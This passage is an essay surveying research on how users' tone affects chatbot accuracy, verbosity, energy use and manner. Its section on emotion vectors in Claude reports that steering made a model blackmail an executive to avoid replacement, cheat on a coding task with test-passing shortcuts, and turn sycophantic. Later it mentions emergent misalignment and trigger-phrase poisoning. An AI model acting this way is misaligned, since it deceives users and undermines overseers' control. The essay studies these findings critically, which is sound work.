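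The gap between the two extremes is four percentage points, or two questions out of fifty. Dobariya and Kumar reported a p-value for it that rounded to zero. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if tone made no difference. But they calculated it from the scores of the ten runs, which all used the same fifty questions, so their test measures the gap against run-to-run noise. It can show whether the gap would probably reappear if someone asked the model the same questions again under the same conditions, but not whether it would appear with fifty new questions, which is what a user would want to know.

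Suppose a teacher tests the same three pupils in arithmetic twice a day for two weeks to find out whether children do better in the morning. If two of them always do, she can be confident about those two. She still knows very little about the rest of the school, and testing the same three for another month wouldn't help.

A net gain of two questions out of fifty is weak evidence that tone affects accuracy, as a sign test shows. The test uses only the questions on which the two tones get different results and counts the changes in each direction. A net gain of two could arise if three questions went from wrong to right under the rude prompt and one went from right to wrong. If tone made no difference, each of the four would have been equally likely to change in either direction. Of the 16 possible outcomes, 10 are at least as lopsided as three to one, so chance alone would produce a split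 at least this lopsided more often than not (p = 10/16 = 0.625).

Even if only two questions changed and both favoured rudeness, p would be 0.5, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rude prompts would have to do better on at least six questions and worse on none for p to fall below that threshold.

Dobariya and Kumar called their experiments preliminary and listed the small number of questions among the limitations. They repeated the test in February 2026, putting the same fifty questions to GPT-4o for a follow-up with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. The neutral prompt, which had beaten both polite ones in 2025, now did worst, at 80.4%. They attributed the overall spread to noise, although their run-level tests still found the very polite and very rude prompts significantly better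 than the neutral one.

So the advantage of rudeness nearly disappeared even on the original questions. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or the first runs may have been less independent of one another than the calculation assumed. Either explanation is a reason not to start insulting chatbots because of the 2025 figures.

### The same insult on 1,446 questions

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reused the "poor creature" insult and the "so kind" request on 1,446 questions from six subjects. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. They averaged each question's results over ten runs and then compared tones question by question, so their margins of error reflect how much the effect varies between questions. The margins of error in the ten-run test on GPT-4o did not include this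 variation.

Tone had few clear effects on accuracy. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher with a neutral prompt than with the insulting one, and Llama scored 3.2 points higher. In professional law, Llama scored 1.9 points higher with the neutral prompt. GPT-4o mini also scored 2.1 points lower in philosophy with a very polite prompt than with a neutral one. Gemini showed no significant effect in any subject.

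Those are four significant results out of 54 comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three. The direction of the results is slightly more informative. Of the 36 comparisons that involved the insult, 27 favoured the more civil prompt and only five favoured the insult. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, the largest gap was 1.9 points, with the rude prompt doing worse. Some intervals in their table are not centred on their estimates, which suggests copying errors, but the intervals for the four significant results are consistent with their estimates.

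Insults probably lower these models' accuracy by about a point or not at all. The test did not include GPT-4o, so it is not a strict replication of the 2025 study. But if rudeness generally raised accuracy by four points, a test this size should have shown some sign of it.

### Large effects that cancel out

A prompt's wording can have large effects on single questions even when its average effect is small. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions, a hundred times each. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate differed between the two by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another.

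Those gaps are far too large to be run-to-run noise, but Meincke and colleagues found that they nearly cancelled out over the whole set of questions. The researchers compared the two wordings on both models by three standards of reliability, and only one of the six comparisons was significant. It favoured "please" on GPT-4o mini, under the standard that counted a question as correct if the model got it right in most of its hundred attempts.

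A 60-point difference between "Please" and "I order you to" on some questions doesn't show that courtesy matters enormously for them. The two prompts differ in wording as well as politeness, and a model that gives two answers similar probabilities might switch between them after almost any change. To test whether politeness matters, researchers could add a second polite version, such as "Kindly answer the following question". If the two polite versions also differ by 60 points on some questions, the model is reacting to wording in general. That seems quite likely, since Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that minor changes of format and wording could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks.

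This also helps to explain how a test of fifty questions could mislead. If models answer many questions more accurately with one wording than another for no obvious reason, a set that small will often include two more questions that favour the insult than favour the other wording. A set of several hundred is much less likely to have as large an imbalance in proportion to its size.

Formatting had a clearer effect than tone in the same experiment. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all hundred attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points. A user who wants reliable answers would do better to think about format than about whether to say "please".

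### Threats, flattery and 570 questions

For the rest of their follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects and added two more extreme tones. One was gushing flattery, and the other was threats, including one to "destroy" the model if it got the question wrong. They tested GPT-4o and three models from 2025: GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

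Tone hardly affected accuracy in two of the four models. GPT-4o ranged from 79.3% under threats to 81.3% with a neutral prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89.4% with a neutral prompt to 90.7% under threats. Accuracy varied much more in the other two. GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% with a neutral prompt to 71.2% under threats, and Flash Lite fell from 70.9% with a neutral prompt to 64.2% under threats and 60.5% under flattery.

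The evidence on Flash Lite is the most convincing because the model gave practically identical answers on every run. With no run-to-run noise to test against, Dobariya and Kumar had to compare questions instead. Relative to the neutral prompt, the model answered a net 59 fewer questions correctly with flattery, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with very rude prompts, all larger drops than chance would readily explain. Polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts did not differ significantly from neutral.

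In July 2026 the same two researchers reported another test of the same four models, again with 570 MMLU questions. For Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, they wrote new openings of similar length and told the models to reason step by step before answering. They also recorded how much the models wrote, in tokens. The averages for two of the models were:

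| Tone | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Flash Lite accuracy | Flash Lite tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 88.63% | 291 | 86.84% | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 88.47% | 286 | 86.49% | 1,979 |
| Polite | 88.70% | 277 | 87.72% | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 87.84% | 270 | 88.25% | 1,222 |
| Rude | 89.04% | 223 | 85.26% | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 88.16% | 261 | 85.96% | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 88.72% | 261 | 87.02% | 1,605 |

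GPT-4o's score differed by only 1.2 points between the best and worst tones, or about seven questions in 570. "Very rude" prompts scored slightly below "very polite" ones, the reverse of the 2025 result. With the neutral prompt alone, the score varied from 86.8% to 89.1% between runs, more than it varied between tones.

Most of the large effects from the earlier test also disappeared. Threats had lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, but it now did slightly better with threats (86.9%) than with a neutral prompt (86.4%). Flattery had lowered Flash Lite's score by ten points and now lowered it by 1.4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral prompt went from the worst of the seven tones to the best.

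The models had the same names and the questions came from the same benchmark, so the new wording and the instruction to reason are the most likely explanations. A model that writes out its reasoning has more chance to recover from a distracting opening. The earlier threats also included personal abuse, while the July threat was to wipe the model's "environment". A label such as "threatening" can evidently cover prompts with very different effects, so a result for one threat may not hold for another.

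One comparison in the July test does hold up. Flash Lite scored three points higher with the neutral prompt than with the rude one, a net difference of 17 questions. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got wrong only under the rude prompt, so it must have got about eight wrong only under the neutral one. A sign test on 25 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is much stronger evidence than a split of three against one. The result is a little weaker than it looks, because it compares the best of seven tones with the worst. The rude prompt also did more than insult the model.

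### Rudeness or a request for brevity

The rude opening in the July test began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." The very rude one included a demand for an answer "without any useless commentary", and the threatening one included a demand for an answer "instantly". The polite opening included a request to evaluate the question carefully. So the prompts whose tone one would expect to shorten the answers also contained instructions to be brief or quick.

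This is a confound, because two things changed together and the experiment can't separate their effects. Kumar and Dobariya made the openings similar in length, but the openings still differ in what they ask for. The same problem affects accuracy. In about 20 of the 25 questions that Flash Lite got wrong only under the rude prompt, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. Under the rude prompt, it answered one physics question in 435 tokens and applied a standard formula that did not fit the case. With the neutral prompt, it wrote 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. A polite request for a quick answer might well have produced the same error.

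In the finding that made news, Kumar and Dobariya reported that the amount of text varied by up to 44.3% depending on tone. Text length affects cost because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The 44.3% figure comes from Flash Lite, which wrote 2,195 tokens on average after the polite prompt and 1,222 after the neutral one, so it measures the saving from switching from polite to neutral. The model wrote 35% more after the rude prompt than after the neutral one. The neutral prompt included a request for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", which may be why it produced the shortest answers.

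Kumar said in an email, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, that rude and threatening language leads to shorter responses and polite or sycophantic language to longer ones. That fairly describes the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o wrote 23% less after the rude prompt than after flattery. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threatening prompt produced longer answers than any of the other six.

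A better experiment would vary tone and brevity separately, using four prompts: a polite request for a short answer, a polite request for a full one, and rude versions of both. If rudeness itself saves tokens, the rude prompts should produce shorter answers than the polite ones at both lengths. If the savings come from the request for brevity, "Please keep it short" should save as many tokens as "Don't waste my time."

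Jim Bennett of Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models in October 2026 (*Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, 2026). He writes that much of the apparent saving from rudeness disappeared once he separated tone from instructions to be brief. One would expect this from the wording of the July prompts, but the source is a vendor's blog post, so the finding is better treated as a lead for further research than as a settled result.

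Rudeness may not even shorten answers in more conversational tasks. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 conversations in which a model gave cooking advice to users who varied in politeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that impolite users got wordy replies that conveyed information less efficiently.

### Quality scores in three languages

Most of what people ask chatbots has no single correct answer, so Mehta and colleagues tried to measure response quality more broadly. They wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish and released them as PLUM. The prompts have five styles: friendly politeness, apologetic deference, blunt challenge ("Seriously? You don't already know"), condescension and plain command. The researchers sent each prompt to five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no earlier conversation,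 after a polite one and after a rude one. This produced 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses.

The best style varied with the model and the language. In English, Claude did best with friendly politeness, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek with plain commands, Gemini with condescension and Llama 3 with blunt challenges. In Spanish, all five models did best with blunt challenges. In Hindi, the highest score of all came from Llama 3 with deferential prompts, but DeepSeek did best with condescending ones.

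Mehta and colleagues say in their summary that polite prompts improved quality by up to 11%, but their English results for the prompts themselves don't support this. Averaged across the five models, plain commands scored 0.628 out of 1, condescension 0.609, blunt challenges 0.599, deference 0.598 and friendly politeness 0.595. The 11% seems to come from the tone of the earlier conversation. Llama scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of about 11%. All five models scored higher in English after a polite conversation than after a rude one, but results in Hindi and Spanish were mixed.

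It isn't clear how much users should care about these scores. Each score averages eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability, conciseness and how smoothly one sentence follows another. None of these measures checks whether the response is true, so a fluent, well-organised wrong answer could outscore a clumsy correct one. The readability formula and grammar checker were designed for English, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish may be due to the measuring tools as much as the models.

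The result about earlier conversation is still worth pursuing because most of the other tests use a single message. People usually lose their temper after several failed attempts, when the input already contains the model's mistakes and the user's complaints. An insult at that point might do more damage than it would at the start, or it might have little effect because the input contains so much else.

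### Results with a short shelf life

As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, most users can no longer choose GPT-4o, the model behind the claim that rudeness works. The models with published scores for each tone date from 2023 to 2025, and comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, so the percentages above may not apply to the chatbots people use today.

Tone can still affect better models, though GPT-4 was steadier than GPT-3.5 under insults, and Dobariya and Kumar suggest that more advanced models are impervious. They base this on GPT-5-nano, which scored above 99% on the original fifty questions whatever the tone. But those questions were too easy for the model to reveal an effect. On the harder MMLU questions, it lost 11 points under threats. A fair test of a newer model would need questions that it often gets wrong.

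No one knows why tone matters when it does, either. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that a prompt's wording affects how much a model reasons, so a threat may lead one model to reason more and another to check for a violation of its rules. They call the details speculative. In the July test they switched off the hidden reasoning of the two Gemini models, and the length of the visible answers still varied with tone, so differences in hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

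The man with the broken spreadsheet can take very little advice about manners from these tests. Calling the chatbot a "useless idiot" probably would not have improved its next attempt, and neither would saying "please". Telling it which cell was wrong and what the cell should have contained would have given it information it could use to correct the mistake.

### The energy used to answer "thank you"

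In April 2025 a user on X wondered how much money OpenAI had lost in electricity costs from people saying "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent–you never know". He gave no calculation, and the last three words suggest that he was joking, but the remark started a serious argument about whether courtesy wastes energy.

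In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ended each of 10,000 conversations with a message of thanks and measured the energy that Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from 2024, used to reply. The average was 0.245 watt-hours, enough to run a 5-watt LED bulb for nearly three minutes. A million such replies would use 245 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in eight or nine days.

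At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one reply would cost about 0.0025 cents, so ten million dollars would pay for about 400 billion replies. OpenAI's costs could be quite different. Its main models are presumably larger, and Delavande and colleagues found that larger models use more energy and tend to write longer replies. But they ran one conversation at a time, whereas commercial services usually process many together, which uses less energy for each. Their figure comes from one model on one machine, so it can't confirm or refute Altman's.

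Delavande and colleagues found that each token of input took about 0.00006 watt-hours and each token of output about 0.002, or 35 times as much. A separate "thank you" uses a lot of energy for its length because the model has to process the conversation again and write a reply.

Adding "please" to a request that the user was going to send anyway adds only a token or so of input. If the answer stays the same length, well over a thousand of these additions would use no more energy than one reply to a "thank you". But if courtesy made this model write 60 extra tokens, they would take about 0.13 watt-hours, more than half the energy used by a separate message of thanks. The confounded experiments don't show whether courtesy itself lengthens answers, because their prompts also included requests for care or brevity.

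So the draft British guidance for civil servants was sensible to discourage separate messages of thanks. Anyone who still wants to thank a chatbot can do so at the start of the next request, at almost no extra cost.

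## Tests of how a user's tone changes a model's manner and conduct

Suppose the man with the broken spreadsheet takes his problem to two other chatbots, and neither can find a formula that works. One tells him so, while the other types the totals he expects straight into the cells, so the column looks right until the figures above it change. A multiple-choice test can't detect this difference, because it records only which option a model picks. It also can't detect whether a model responds coldly, puts less work into an explanation, or agrees with a user who is wrong. Tone could affect any of these without changing accuracy scores.

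### Whether ChatGPT returns an insult

People tend to answer politeness with politeness and insults with insults. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT does the same, using five real arguments over parking spaces that people had filmed and posted on YouTube. For every turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the setting and the argument up to that point, then asked it to give "the most plausible response" by the next speaker and explain its choice.

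They then scored the real and generated turns by counting insulting phrases, rude words and uses of "you", with an adjustment for length. Before the adjustment, "idiot" scores 3, adding a swear word makes it 4, and adding "you" makes it 5.

ChatGPT's turns were on average about half a point milder than the real ones. They contained less swearing but more sarcasm and other indirect digs, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. When one man threatened to splatter another's glasses over his face, the real reply was an obscenity and ChatGPT's was "real tough guy, aren't you?" ChatGPT was occasionally ruder than the people. Where a woman had said "Excuse me" and asked someone to move, ChatGPT had her say "Jesus, get a grip".

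Its turns also got ruder as the arguments went on, eventually including the insult "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch someone's car. Rudeness rose by an average of 0.08 points per turn, so it would take about 12 turns to rise one point, roughly the value of one swear word. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.14 points per turn, so a one-point rise could take anywhere from seven to a hundred turns.

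In the experiment, ChatGPT was writing lines for angry drivers, much as the novelist's chatbot writes lines for a humiliated wife, and a plausible line for an angry driver is often rude. Nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself, so the experiment doesn't support the claim in the university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

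The script also matters for the claim about escalation, because it followed what the real drivers had said, whatever ChatGPT proposed. A calming reply could not calm anyone down. If the drivers got angrier, a model that predicted their next lines well would get ruder too. Tantucci and Culpeper could check this by running the same test on arguments in which people gradually make up. If ChatGPT's lines softened, it would be following the script rather than losing its restraint.

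An experiment by Quan and Chen (2025) is more directly relevant to ordinary users, because they sent the rude messages to ChatGPT itself. According to Tantucci and Culpeper's summary, ChatGPT was less engaged when prompts were impolite than when they were polite, but not clearly rude. A user who insults a chatbot may therefore be more likely to get a less engaged reply than a rude one.

### Altering emotion concepts inside Claude

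A model's manner could change because something inside it changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. They found what they call functional emotions, internal states that affect a model's behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything.

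The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed the stories. For example, they averaged the numbers for the "desperate" stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The remaining pattern, called a vector, represents what is distinctive about desperation. They also removed patterns that showed up in emotionally neutral text.

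The vectors seem to track meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active.

The researchers tested whether the vectors influence behaviour by steering the model, which means adding the vectors to its internal numbers, or subtracting them, while it worked. In one scenario, Claude played a company's email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was possible without cheating. It could use a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong totals for other lists.

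| Change to the model's internal state | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often detected that the scenario was a test. A pattern similar to the adding task's appeared across seven impossible programming tasks, where the cheating rate rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased.

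These effects on honesty are large, and a user might not notice them. When the researchers increased "desperate" in the adding task, Claude cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. A model can therefore write a polite, competent-looking reply while in a state that makes it more likely to cheat.

Increasing the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and decreasing them made it harsher. One test message came from a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed and suggested ways to test the idea. With "loving" increased, it called his ability "a profound gift". If kind words from users did make Claude more "loving", some of those users would get worse advice.

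### From steering to saying "please"

Popular accounts have used these results to draw conclusions about manners. *Why Saying “Thank You” to Your Chatbot Might Actually Make It Work* (Machajewski, 2026) suggests that thanking Claude may nudge it into a state in which it produces better work. For that to be true, thanks would have to produce the state, and the state would have to improve the work. Steering tests only whether a state affects behaviour, because the researchers create the state themselves. Similarly, a drug trial could show that adrenaline raises the heart rate without showing that a curt email releases enough adrenaline to have that effect.

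The paper contains a little evidence about how users' messages affect the model. In one test message, the user called Claude's last response "completely unhelpful" and a waste of time. The "loving" vector rose as the model prepared to answer, as it did with all eight messages in that test, and the reply began "I appreciate you being direct with me." The reply doesn't sound hurt, but this is only one message, and the researchers had no courteous version of the same complaint to compare it with.

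In several examples, activation of "desperate" rose without steering, in response to circumstances rather than rudeness. It rose when Claude's code kept failing its tests and when Claude noticed how much of its text allowance it had used. In one version of the blackmail scenario, it rose when the email assistant read that its capabilities were about to be restricted. A user who politely insists on an impossible deadline might activate it more than one who swears about an easy deadline.

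Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters to the text at that point. They found no lasting pattern that carried the assistant's own emotion through a conversation, though the model can still draw on what came earlier when needed. It would therefore be misleading to say that a user's courtesy puts Claude in a lasting good mood. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects on similar grounds to calling these states emotions. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations alter its output without doing this.

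*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states in language models matter for safety. It proposes checking whether several measures of a state agree, and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A test of how tone affects a model would also have to separate the effect of rudeness from that of bad news, since a kind editor who returns a draft for the fifth time conveys failure as clearly as a rude one.

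Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same impossible programming task in a courteous, neutral or insulting message, with identical instructions in each. They would measure both the "desperate" vector and the rate of cheating. If insults raised both, they could repeat the insulting version while holding the vector at the level measured with the neutral message. If the extra cheating then disappeared, that would be good evidence that rudeness increases cheating through that state.

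### Happiness scores for 56 models

Later in April 2026, news reports said that thanking an AI makes it happier. They were describing *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety study in which Richard Ren and colleagues examined what they call functional wellbeing. The term refers to a system behaving as though some experiences are good for it and others are bad. The study takes no position on whether any system is conscious.

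*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the main measure. The researchers gave a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They calculated a score for each kind of conversation from many such choices, much as a chess federation calculates ratings from wins and losses. They also estimated a zero point to separate good experiences from bad ones. As a check, they asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after a conversation.

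The Center for AI Safety lists average scores for 18 kinds of interaction. Positive personal reflection scored highest at +2.30, and creative or intellectual work scored +1.32. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, violent threats −1.33, and attempts to get around the model's safety rules −1.63. The statement "AIs are happier when you thank them" accompanies the list, but thanks has no separate score. The gap between creative work and threats doesn't measure the effect of saying "thank you", because those conversations differ in almost every other way too.

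Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34, almost the same as violent threats, although a person who asks for help in a crisis is not mistreating the chatbot. The score evidently reflects how grim a conversation is as well as how the user behaves. It is therefore a poor guide to manners, since maximising it would require users to keep their troubles to themselves.

Williams also doubts that the questions measure anything like pleasure, arguing that the evidence does not adequately separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements, role-play, or judgements about what a situation would feel like. For example, most readers of a novel could say which of two scenes made the butler happier, and they would probably choose the one in which somebody thanks him. A language model trained on human writing could make the same kind of judgement about a character called "Assistant".

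The study's other measures answer only part of this objection. Across 42 models, the correlation between the 1-to-7 ratings and the choices averaged 0.47, which is moderate, and was stronger in larger models. The researchers could inspect the internal numbers of twelve models, and these predicted the choices with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the scores did (84.6%). This shows that the models represent the preference internally, but they would presumably also represent a preference about a butler.

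The behavioural results matter more to someone who only wants to know how a chatbot will act. According to PCWorld's *Rude to ChatGPT?* (2026), models in a negative state gave flatter, more perfunctory replies and, when researchers gave them a "stop button" that ended the conversation, pressed it far more often. But the negative conversations included tedious work and attempts to break the model's rules, so these results do not isolate the effect of rudeness either.

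None of this shows that thanking a model improves its work. The wellbeing scores come from the models' own choices and ratings, not from independent judges comparing replies to courteous and rude users. PCWorld reports that the paper cautions that being nice to an AI won't make its responses better. The researchers also created "euphorics", inputs optimised to raise the scores as far as possible, including a passage about warm sunlight, fresh bread and children's laughter. These raised the scores without harming the models' capabilities, which suggests that the scores and the quality of work can change independently. Larger models also scored consistently lower than smaller ones from the same company, although larger models are usually better at their work.

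### Whether conversations today shape later models

Even if an insult has no effect on a model's next answer, it might affect future models, because companies train models partly on conversations with users. OpenAI does this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked users of its consumer apps whether it may do the same. Both exclude business customers' conversations by default. The argument is that if enough people abuse chatbots, later models may learn that people and AI systems treat each other this way.

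Even a small amount of training can sometimes change a model's manner. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. But every training example had the same fault and showed the assistant behaving badly, whereas in a rude conversation the user is usually the one behaving badly.

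Companies generally train chatbots to produce the assistant's replies in a dialogue, not the user's messages, so an insult serves mainly as context for the reply. Training on a calm, helpful reply could make the next model better at dealing with angry people, while training on a grovelling one may make it grovel more. Companies also decide which conversations to keep, and may discard abusive ones. So nobody can safely assume that an insult makes later models worse.

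One user's share would be tiny in any case. Suppose a company trains on 100 million conversations, and users are rude in 0.9% of them, the rate that Shao and colleagues found for Claude. That makes 900,000 rude conversations, and the man with the spreadsheet has added one. If he insulted the chatbot every day for a year and the company kept every conversation, he would increase the number of rude conversations by 0.04%.

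A small share of the training data can occasionally have a large effect. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could train models of very different sizes to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The phrase meant nothing until the researchers planted it, so no other documents trained the models to respond differently. Insults, however, are already common in human writing, so the effect of a few more would be diluted by all the rest.

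Even a tiny share can matter, because hundreds of millions of people may use the later model. Suppose those 900,000 rude conversations together caused the next model to give 900,000 more curt replies. The man's share would be one curt reply to one stranger. That would give him a reason to hold back, about as strong as the reason not to be short with a shop assistant once. The reason is even weaker if his insult might be discarded, or might even help.

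Researchers could measure the effect by rewriting users' insults as civil complaints in a large set of real conversations, leaving the assistant's replies unchanged. They would train one copy of a model on the originals and another on the rewritten versions, and compare how the two responded to new users. If the copies behaved alike, the training-data argument would be much weaker. If they differed, the model's developer could fix the problem by rewriting or filtering the data, which would be far more effective than asking millions of people to be polite.

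### Prudence and the people who depend on the answer

The essay *Considerations regarding being nice to AIs* illustrates the practical case for courtesy with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If a generous tip makes the zombie do a better job, it may be smart to offer one even though the zombie can't enjoy it. The same would be true of courtesy to a chatbot if it improved the chatbot's work.

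This is a prudential reason, one that appeals to what the user wants. A cyclist has the same sort of reason to oil her chain. If she neglects it and has a slow ride, she has been foolish but hasn't wronged anyone.

A prudential reason becomes a moral one when the bad result would harm someone else. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to check a dose, and insulting it makes an error more likely. Her duty to her patient then gives her a moral reason not to insult it. Its strength depends on how much the insult raises the risk and how bad the error would be. The accuracy tests suggest that insults usually make little or no difference, so the reason is weak for most tasks. It would be stronger if rudeness turned out to make models cheat, because a nurse can spot a cold reply more easily than a made-up figure.

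The same reasoning would favour rudeness if rudeness worked. If a threat made the chatbot more likely to catch a fatal overdose, the nurse ought to threaten it, unless she had a stronger reason not to. People who recommend politeness because it gets better answers should be prepared to change their advice when the next model comes out.

A program could rewrite every message before it reaches the chatbot. If a user typed "useless idiot", the program would send "That formula is still wrong. Please try again." If the only reasons for civility were better answers and better training data, the user could then type whatever he liked. Anyone who still thinks he shouldn't must be worried about the user himself or the people around him.
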